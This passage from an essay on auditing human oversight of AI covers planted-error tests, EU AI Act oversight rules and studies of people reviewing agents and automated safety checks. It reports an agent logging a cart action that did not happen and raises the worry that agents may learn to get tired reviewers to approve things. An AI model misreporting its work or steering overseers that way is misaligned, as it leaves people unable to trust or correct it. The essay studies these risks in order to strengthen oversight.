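The first group's unaided answers were no less accurate at the end than at the beginning, and they were more accurate than the final answers the group gave after seeing the AI's output. Participants must therefore have given up more right answers than wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

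The experiment was artificial, since few medical systems go from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 cases. The decline always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the result. In the last ten recordings, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its visual display as a further clue, which makes it hard to tell what caused the result there. Still, most participants missed a collapse far more obvious than anything they would probably meet at work. An auditor who plants a run of errors should therefore count how many the overseer stops, and also record whether the overseer reports a problem with the system and after how many errors.

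### How many errors to plant

An overseer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 90%, but 20 errors are too few to fix the true rate at all precisely. A standard way to calculate the range of plausible values is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If an overseer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The overseer could plausibly be missing anywhere from about 3% to 30% of errors.

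Scoring 95% on a test doesn't show that an overseer catches at least 95% of errors. Catching 95 of 100 planted errors, for example, gives a confidence interval of about 89% to 98%. The smallest test that can support the claim with 95% confidence has 59 planted errors, and the overseer must catch them all. An overseer with a true detection rate of only 95% would catch all 59 about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). The takeover drills needed about 60 successes in a row for the same reason.

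This is a harsh test, because a single miss fails it. A larger test can allow some misses and still support the same claim.

| Planted errors | Most misses allowed | Chance that an overseer who truly catches 98% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 208 | 5 | 76% |

With 59 errors, the auditor would fail most overseers who are in fact good enough. With 208, about three in four would pass.

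These numbers apply to each type of error separately. Suppose the refund test contains 80 wrong amounts and 20 payments to the wrong customer, and overseers catch 78 of the first and 8 of the second. The combined catch rate is 86%, but only because the auditor planted four times as many wrong amounts. If the agent's real errors are split evenly between the two types, overseers will catch about 69% of them. Because the combined rate depends on the mix of errors in the test, the auditor should report a separate rate and interval for each type. For payments to the wrong customer, the interval is wide, running from 22% to 61%, but even the upper end is a poor catch rate.

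Testing four types with 59 errors each takes 236 planted errors. An overseer whose true detection rate is 98% for every type would have less than a 1% chance of catching them all. Most organisations will have to accept a weaker claim or test only the types of error that could do serious harm.

Testing a team brings a further complication, because results from the same person tend to resemble each other. If ten overseers each get six planted errors, the 60 results contain less information than 60 results from 60 people. A common correction is:

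effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of errors per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. If ρ is 0.2, the 60 errors provide only as much information as 30 independent ones. A team's average also may not show that one member catches almost nothing.

Precision also conflicts with realism. If an agent gets 2 in 1,000 outputs wrong, planting one error per 100 outputs makes errors about six times as common. At that rate, an overseer who reviews 100 outputs a day will see 59 planted errors in about three months. Planting one per 500 would be more realistic, but reaching 59 would take more than a year. An auditor who needs an answer sooner can plant errors more often, as long as they report that the measured detection rate is probably too high.

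### Consent, cost and vigilance

Secret tests can feel like a trap, and staff who see them that way may put their effort into spotting the tests. The radiologists in the mammogram study gave written consent, and a hospital ethics board approved the study. Employers can copy most of this by telling staff in advance that planted errors will appear, who will see individual scores and what will happen to people who do badly, while keeping the dates and types of error secret. But employees may find it much harder to refuse than study volunteers do, which is a good reason for managers to be careful with the scores.

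An overseer can also score low by chance. With 20 planted errors, an overseer who catches 90% of errors on average has about a one in eight chance of scoring 80% or less. It is reasonable to respond to such a score with extra training, but not with dismissal.

Planted errors usually take up little of the overseers' time. At two minutes each, 59 of them take about two hours. Preparing convincing errors and keeping them out of the real records probably takes much longer, and Evans and colleagues describe their process as challenging. A planted error can also waste other people's time if the overseer reports it to colleagues before anyone reveals that it was planted, so someone who knows about the test should be available whenever it is running.

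Testing also changes how people work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched displays of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, adding extra displays that all contained a target raised the share of targets they found in the ordinary displays from 69% to 74%. This happened even without feedback on the extra displays, although feedback seemed to help students find the targets that rarely appeared in those displays.

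In another experiment, students searched for two different letters. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that one. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most, which may explain the difference. An organisation that plants only wrong amounts may therefore make its overseers better at finding wrong amounts but not other errors. But the students were searching among simple shapes, and a quarter of the displays were planted, so the effect could be much smaller for someone reviewing refunds with one planted error in 100.

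Planted items can also make people too suspicious. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people compete to label medical images. A third of the images were test items with known answers, and participants got feedback after each one. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test items did too, participants missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half of the test items were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar trade-off in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only adding short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

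Planting known cases may not be the best way to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not lead to a larger share of cancers being caught than having two people screen each case.

A catch rate measured during a test partly reflects the test itself, because planted errors may make overseers more vigilant. If an organisation plants errors for a month and then stops, its overseers will probably catch fewer errors afterwards than the result suggests. If it plants them permanently, as airports do, any extra vigilance is part of normal working conditions, and the measured rate better predicts how well overseers will catch real errors of the same kind.

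## Reaching an audit finding

After collecting logs, awareness scores, stop times and a catch rate, an auditor has to combine them into a finding that answers a specific question. For many organisations, that question comes from a law.

### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them "effectively". Providers must also supply the systems so that overseers "are enabled" to do five things: understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

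Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

Neither duty applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies need weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

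Read literally, Article 14 requires arrangements for oversight. A provider can enable an overseer to interpret an output correctly without anyone checking whether the overseer does. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors and prescribes no test. Article 26 comes closer to requiring ability because it mentions competence, but it doesn't specify how a deployer should demonstrate that competence.

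Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading of Article 14. It requires oversight to be effective, and they think this requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures worked. Their reading fits Article 14's stated aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but courts haven't had a chance to settle the question. An organisation that wants to comply under either reading needs evidence that its overseers are able to intervene.

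The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still count as making automated decisions under the GDPR.

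The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, puts more weight on results. Its paper *TechDispatch #2/2025* (September 2025) disclaims any legal interpretation but defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. It recommends regular external audits and suggests putting simulated anomalies into overseers' work, partly to collect data on how ready they are.

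The paper's list of things to audit is weaker than its definition because it omits the share of errors that overseers catch. The list covers how far overseers depend on the system, when they see its output, how usable the screens are, and training and workplace culture. As an example of dependence, the paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask questions, and an agreement rate can't justify more than that. The paper is also rather too positive about threat image projection, given that screeners at one airport rated a third of the projected images as unrealistic.

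More official guidance is on the way. The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but they cover only which systems count as high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft clarifies that a company can't take a system out of the high-risk category by putting a person in charge of it.

A draft European standard on human oversight could matter much more. Under the AI Act, once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes headings such as "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias", so the drafters are at least considering reaction time and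 testing. DIN, the German standards body, took public comments on the draft until October 2026. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the same project, describes the standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Overseers usually work for deployers, so a provider could test a system with its own volunteers without showing how well a customer's staff would do.

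### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence differ in how many steps they cover, from noticing an error to averting harm. The table starts with the weakest kind.

| Evidence of | Typical source | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Rotas, log-ins, approvals | Someone was on duty and responded | They looked at the output |
| Attention | Gaze, review times, files opened | They looked at the relevant material | They understood it |
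| Awareness | Awareness probes | They knew certain facts at that moment | They would recognise an error and act on it |
| Speed | Stop drills | They can act within the time budget after a cue | They would notice an error without the cue |
| Detection | Planted errors | They reject roughly this share of these kinds of error | Their rejection prevents the harm |
| Successful correction | Planted errors followed to the final outcome | They avert the harm in roughly this share of cases | They would do as well with other errors or in other conditions |

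Auditors can use simple records, such as file-access logs, to rule out an overseer's capacity to catch an error. Someone who never opened a file can't have spotted an error that appears only in that file, however well they did in training. A log showing that they opened it is little evidence that they could spot the error, because many people open a file and miss what is in it. To establish that capacity, auditors need to test whether the overseer finds planted errors.

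Speed and awareness are hard to rank because they concern different steps in an intervention. An overseer may stop an agent within seconds of an alarm without knowing what it was doing, or may hesitate despite knowing exactly what it is doing. If the catch rate is high and the corrections arrive in time, an auditor can probably skip the probes. They are most useful when the catch rate is low and someone has to work out why.

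A finding about detection also needs a false alarm rate. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can make people discount good output, which costs the deployer money and may violate the rights of the people whose cases it decides.

### A worked audit

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to propose a decision on each housing benefit claim. Six caseworkers approve or reject the proposals alongside their other duties. The agency tells the public that trained staff catch the system's mistakes before they affect anyone.

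The auditor first asks the agency to define "catch". The agency agrees that caseworkers should stop at least 80% of the errors that would change a payment, before the decision letter goes out that evening. They need to settle this before anyone sees the results, because almost any catch rate can look acceptable afterwards. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) make a similar point about audits in general: an organisation can justify nearly any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible.

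The auditor then collects the following evidence.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals approved in October | 11,760 of 12,000 (98%) |
| Median review time | 40 seconds |
| Perception questions answered correctly | 54 of 60 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 39 of 60 |
| Projection questions answered correctly | 33 of 60 |
| Planted errors caught at first review | 11 of 30 |
| Planted errors that ended in a correct decision | 8 of 30 |

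The auditor can't interpret the 98% approval rate without knowing how often the system is wrong. Experts recheck 400 random proposals from October and find 12 errors, or 3%. That suggests about 360 errors among the 12,000 proposals, of which the 240 rejections could have caught at most two thirds. But a sample of 400 is compatible with an error rate between 1.7% and 5.2%. At the lower end, there were about 207 errors, and the caseworkers could have caught them all.

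The experts also recheck the 240 rejections and find that 130 of the rejected proposals were wrong and 110 were correct. The caseworkers caught 130 of about 360 errors, or about 36%, with a plausible range of 21% to 63%. Their false alarm rate was about 1%, so they weren't being too suspicious.

Review times add evidence here because the auditor has measured how long a check takes. Every claim comes with payslips or bank statements, and even the agency's quickest experts need 90 seconds to compare them with the proposal. The median review took 40 seconds, so at least half the reviews can't have included that comparison.

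For the probes, the auditor waits until a caseworker has read a claim, then blanks the screen and asks yes-or-no questions. A perception question might be whether the system proposed a refusal, and a comprehension question might be whether the proposed amount takes account of the claimant's second job. A projection question might be whether the claimant's payment will fall next month if the proposal goes through. After the usual correction for guessing, the caseworkers knew about 80% of the perception answers, 30% of the comprehension answers and 10% of the projection answers. They could usually report what the system proposed but often didn't know what the proposal was based on.

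Over the next eight weeks, the auditor plants 30 errors, five for each caseworker, among roughly 24,000 real proposals. This hardly changes how common errors are, so the caseworkers have little reason to become more alert. They catch 11, or 37%. The Wilson interval from the section on planted errors runs from 22% to 54%. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 30 errors provide only about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 18% and 60%. Both intervals are well below the agency's target.

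Caseworkers caught 8 of 12 planted errors that were visible on the summary page, but just 3 of 18 that were visible only in the claimant's documents. In 13 of the 15 cases where they missed the latter, they never opened the documents, according to the log.

The auditor also follows each rejected claim to the end of the process, with payments blocked. In 3 of the 11 cases, the system proposed the same decision again the next day and a different caseworker approved it. So only 8 of the 30 errors (27%) ended in a correct decision.

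The auditor could write the finding like this:

The evidence does not support the agency's claim that its staff catch the system's mistakes. In an eight-week test during normal work, staff caught 11 of 30 planted errors (37%, with a plausible range of 18% to 60%), against the agency's target of 80%. The catch rate for real decisions from October was similar, at 36%. Staff caught 3 of the 18 planted errors that appeared only in claimants' documents, and in most of the cases they missed, they had not opened the documents. They caught 8 of the 12 on the summary page, which is too few cases to tell whether they meet the target there. Three of the 11 proposals they rejected went through the next day. If October was typical, about 230 wrong decisions a month get past review, though the number could be anywhere from 80 to 490.

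The audit hasn't established why the caseworkers left the documents closed, so this finding doesn't show that they were careless. They may have had too many claims, or a screen that made the documents hard to find. The finding also isn't a basis for ranking the six caseworkers. Even if they were all equally good at catching each type of error, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one of them catching none of their five errors.

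Thirty planted errors were enough to show that this team falls well short of the target, but a good team could barely have shown that it meets the target with so few. The caseworkers would have needed to catch 29, because 28 catches would give an interval that starts at 79%. An auditor who expects a team to do well therefore has to plan a larger test than one who expects it to do badly.

### When an indicator becomes a target

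An agency that receives this finding may order its staff to reject more proposals, spend longer on each one or explain every approval in writing. Each of these changes would improve the log but might not improve the catch rate, because people who have to produce a number can often find an easier way than doing the work. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

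A rejection quota shows the problem most clearly. Suppose the agency requires caseworkers to reject 5% of proposals, or 600 a month instead of 240. If they choose the extra 360 at random from those they would have approved, they will stop about 7 more errors and hold up about 353 correct claims. The agency could meet its quota and still miss more than 220 errors a month. Even caseworkers who caught every error would have to reject correct proposals to reach 600, because there are only about 360 errors a month. Documented cases of such quotas for people overseeing AI seem to be rare, perhaps because the mistaken rejections are so visible.

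With a minimum viewing time of 90 seconds, a caseworker can open a claim, answer an email and come back to approve it. The agency can then no longer use forty-second reviews as evidence that nobody compared the documents, because every review looks long enough. The closest documented case comes from the Volvo experiments, where holding the wheel stopped being a useful sign once it was compulsory. An auditor can check whether reviews bunch just above the minimum. If a large share last between 90 and 95 seconds, caseworkers are probably waiting for the time to pass.

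Written explanations have a similar problem, as the meaningless override reasons at the Alabama hospital showed. A comment that cites a specific figure from the claimant's payslip is harder to fake than "reviewed, no issues", although an overseer could now have a chatbot write such a comment.

The best-documented case of performance targets undermining human review is Robodebt, a scheme that Australia ran from 2016 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, influenced by targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

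Robodebt shows that a target for output leaves overseers with little reason to look for errors. It isn't quite an example of a spoiled indicator, since nobody seems to have treated the number of notices as a sign of careful checking, but this problem is simpler and probably more common. To find it, an auditor should ask about staff's daily targets as well as their oversight duties. In the housing benefit example, a target of 100 claims a day might explain the closed documents better than a lack of skill.

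Catch rates can become targets too. Caseworkers would have a reason to learn what a planted claim looks like, as airport screeners do with projected threats. A catch rate is harder to fake than a viewing time, as long as the planted errors keep changing and look like real ones. Comparing the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for real ones, as in the worked audit, is a good way to notice if they start to diverge.

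### Seeing the error and being unable to stop it

Overseers may also have a low catch rate because they see errors but lack the power to stop them, or expect to suffer for trying.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An audit of permissions in those offices would have found that every adviser could change a jobseeker's category, but it would have missed any instruction not to.

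In 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to correct grades or change how the regulator applied the algorithm. This kind of oversight differs from reviewing cases one by one, but it has the same weakness, because overseers can understand a system's faults without being able to correct them.

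Pressure can also affect overseers without any prohibition. The EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending worked with AI recommendations, some from a system designed to reduce bias and some from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. Sterz and colleagues would call this a lack of fitting intentions. An auditor who recommended more training in recognising bias could easily be addressing the wrong problem.

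To separate inability from lack of authority, an auditor can run the same kind of test twice. Suppose overseers reject 12 of 30 planted errors in their normal queue, but identify 26 of 30 similar errors in a private session whose results their managers won't see. Some of the gap will come from having more time and knowing it is a test, as with the radiologists who did better in the laboratory. But if overseers say they noticed many of the errors they let through in the queue, the auditor should look at what happens to people who reject the AI's outputs.

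The auditor can use records of the last 20 rejections to find out how long each one took to write up, whether a manager reversed it, and whether it counted against the person's daily target. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a form that takes 12 minutes, the organisation is penalising rejection, whatever its policy. The auditor can also ask when somebody last stopped the whole system and what happened to that person.

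Overseers who lack the authority to intervene may still be blamed. The EDPS warns against scapegoating overseers and recommends asking why the system and procedures left them unable to act. This is consistent with Sterz and colleagues' view of moral responsibility. A finding should therefore state whether overseers missed errors or noticed them but couldn't act, because readers given only a catch rate of 37% may assume the overseers missed the rest.

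### The case against testing people directly

Many organisations would rather fill in a checklist than run tests. Langer and colleagues describe items that a checklist based on Article 14 might include, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. They accept that an organisation can get credit for compliance by completing a checklist without making its oversight effective, but they also take the objections to testing seriously.

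Cost is the most obvious obstacle to testing. Tests take time and people who can design experiments and interpret the results, and small companies may have neither. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies want to impose that expense on every high-risk system.

Testing takes time, though perhaps less than it sounds. In the housing benefit audit, experts rechecked 640 claims, which would take about 53 hours at five minutes each. If each planted claim takes an hour to prepare, the total is 83 hours, or roughly two weeks' work for one person, plus the time for the probes and the analysis. That seems reasonable for an office that may be making 230 wrong decisions a month about people's housing, but it would be excessive for a tool that suggests meeting times. Article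 14 requires measures in proportion to the risk, and an organisation can scale its tests in the same way.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by testing when the checklist result isn't clear enough. But a checklist result can be clear and still wrong. The benefit office could truthfully tick every box, since its staff had training, authority and a reject button. It would be safer to choose which systems to test based on the harm they could cause, and to use the checklist to find problems that don't need a test, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

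Tests are also artificial, but this casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. Overseers may behave differently when they know that some errors are fake, and most of the known distortions, such as blatant errors, extra alertness and a high error rate, make overseers look better than they are. If a team catches 37% of errors in such a test, it is unlikely to do much better in ordinary work, unless the planted errors were unusually hard. Langer and colleagues also point out that results from one setting may not carry over to another. That problem applies just as much to a certificate from a training course, and it is a reason to test the people who do the job.

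The critics have a stronger case when people disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI system that selects job applicants, whose provider treats it as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and breaks the rule. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a careful overseer might review the applicants and judge the selection fair. Planting this as an "error" would test whether the overseer agrees with the provider. An auditor can still plant clear mistakes, such as a rejected applicant whose qualifications the system misread, but should then state in the finding that the test didn't cover judgements of fairness.

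Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that it is hard to prove afterwards that someone relied too much on a machine. A single bad decision is rarely enough, and re-enacting the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps can mislead, since the ear specialists made accurate diagnoses in three seconds. These difficulties are a good reason to test beforehand, when testing is cheaper and nobody is yet defending a particular decision.

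The last objection is the strain on staff. People may find it humiliating to fail a secret test, and they may worry about their jobs even if managers promise not to punish them. Anxious overseers might also start rejecting good work to be safe. Giving staff advance notice or giving managers only team results would reduce the strain, but probably not remove it. The alternatives are also hard on staff, though. Organisations that don't test their overseers often monitor them in other ways, and a camera that follows someone's eyes all day is arguably more intrusive than five planted claims in eight weeks, and provides weaker evidence. An untested overseer also risks learning that the job was impossible only after an approval logged under their name has harmed someone.

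## Retesting after the review process is changed

An organisation whose overseers miss most planted errors will probably change something such as the review screen, the number of approvals or the training. It should then repeat the tests that exposed the problem, because a change can make the records look better without raising the catch rate.

This may have happened in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which describes three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

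In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and checked them with the ordinary display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got wrong 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

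The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" version explained the answer in text linked to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to that process.

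For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full list of steps and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts of catches and false alarms below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Old display | New display |
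|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Reviewers caught 54% of the wrong answers with each display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. A manager who looked only at speed and overall confidence would have concluded that the new display worked. But with only 24 wrong answers per display, the true catch rate could have risen or fallen by almost 30 percentage points. The time saving could also be due to chance.

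The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the old display, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so rechecking their least confident approvals would have found some of the errors. That difference disappeared with the new display. This finding rests on 11 missed errors per display, but it has a plausible cause. The researchers wrote the requirements by hand from the agent's own record, and if that record incorrectly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick.

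### Asking for fewer approvals

A popular remedy for approval fatigue is to ask reviewers for approval less often, and only for actions that matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending them more actions can make the outcome less safe. The result is plausible, but it comes from a model rather than a test on people. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but they also missed most of the early ones, so shorter sessions alone would still let most through.

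Yan's experiment included a third group, of 35 people, who set standing permissions in advance. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who had to approve everything.

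The rules themselves let few overreaching actions through. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. In the group that had to approve every action, that share was 40%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group. Still, the rules group reported about as much control as everyone else, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

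Cutting out harmless prompts is probably still sensible, since it saves reviewers' time, but an organisation shouldn't assume that they will judge the remaining prompts better.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

In the only failed pizza order, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Overseers can't catch this kind of error if they rely on the agent's log.

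Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three things people could be shown instead. They asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about animal conservation. About 30% of those answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. The catch and false alarm rates below are estimates from the published averages.

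| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

People with the AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others, yet overall accuracy and confidence barely differed. Accuracy was similar because most answers were correct and people with the explanation rejected very few of those.

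The test was harsh on AI explanations because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. But an agent's summary of its own work may well justify that work whether or not it is right. Of the changes to an overseer's job discussed here, replacing the agent's account with source material has the best experimental support. However, the passages caused more false alarms than the full article, which would matter a great deal if only 2% of answers were wrong.

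People given source material don't always use it well. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all but 3 of 208 participants opened at least some of the evidence. When the AI's advice was wrong, they still followed it 36% of the time, and the type of explanation made little difference.

For long tasks, someone also has to find the relevant evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that organises the code and the record of the agent's actions so that a monitor can trace each decision to its source. The tool helped eight AI models find important decisions in most of the tests. It is not yet known whether it helps people catch more errors.

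### Practice without the AI, rotation and workload

Overseers who always work with an AI checker may get worse at working without it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous), the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly. The study doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill, but it is a good reason to test overseers with the AI switched off.

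Some regulators already require practice. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. But Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of this evidence isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to detect errors.

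They also point out that a promise to retrain people after the AI fails gives no protection until the retraining takes effect. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. Reviewers would have to be 37% above the required skill level when the AI fails to still meet it three months later (1/0.9³ = 1.37).

Rotation and workload limits have the weakest evidence. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts and moving people between tasks with and without AI. These ideas are reasonable, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test any of them on people overseeing agents. The testers made fewer catches late in their sessions, which gives some support to breaks. Rotation could backfire if new overseers don't know what the agent has been doing.

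### Supporting overseers or replacing most of their decisions

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill the job requires. They want developers to give overseers' cognitive needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities. Besides breaks and rotation, they suggest grouping related actions into one review, planting errors and giving overseers who miss them a break or retraining, and removing targets that reward volume. They also suggest recording the overseer's view before showing the agent's recommendation, although a similar step didn't help the doctors who classified heart sounds.

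Their case rests on decades of research on automation, newer studies of how AI use affects thinking, and complaints users have posted online. This evidence supports their diagnosis better than their remedies, since they ran no experiment and some of the remedies are new. They also worry that training agents on users' approvals will make the agents good at getting tired people to approve things. That concern is reasonable, but they present it as a possibility, not something they have observed.

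Anthropic took most of the decisions away from people by making its automated check the default. The evidence for this change is more direct, because the check stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did. Anthropic also improved the check using attacks from the safety company Apollo Research that had got past it. Apollo then retested the check with other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Any retest of human overseers should likewise use errors they haven't seen, and check whether they now miss errors they would have caught before the change.

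The two positions are closer than they seem. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But Anthropic doesn't report how often such reviews catch problems. If people review a change to a live database the way the testers reviewed their prompts, following this advice will offer little protection.

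Anthropic's evidence is much stronger for blatantly dangerous commands, even though the company sells the product. But it compared the automated check with people using ordinary prompts, not with people who had the support that Mitchell and colleagues want. Neither side has shown whether people or the automated check would do better when the danger depends on something only the user knows, such as which of two databases customers are using. Testing well-supported overseers and the check on the same planted errors of this kind would help settle the question.

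Automating the routine checks may also make the people kept as a backup worse at checking. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent automated checker detected 99% of errors while the checker worked, but only 22% when the checker first failed, because the organisation had stopped keeping its staff in practice. With a weaker checker, the figures were 87% and 75%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the problem could easily arise in Claude Code. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software resumes asking the user for approval. A user who hasn't reviewed a command for weeks then has to judge an agent that keeps attempting actions the check flags as risky.

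### A before-and-after test

Suppose the benefits office from the worked audit redesigns its screen so that each claimant's documents appear beside the system's proposal. The log no longer records who chose to open the documents, because everyone now has them on screen. The office needs to find out whether its caseworkers now catch more of the errors, and would consider a rise from 40% to 60% worthwhile.

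The number of planted errors needed in each round is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates before and after, and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a change when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 40% to 60%, n is 97.

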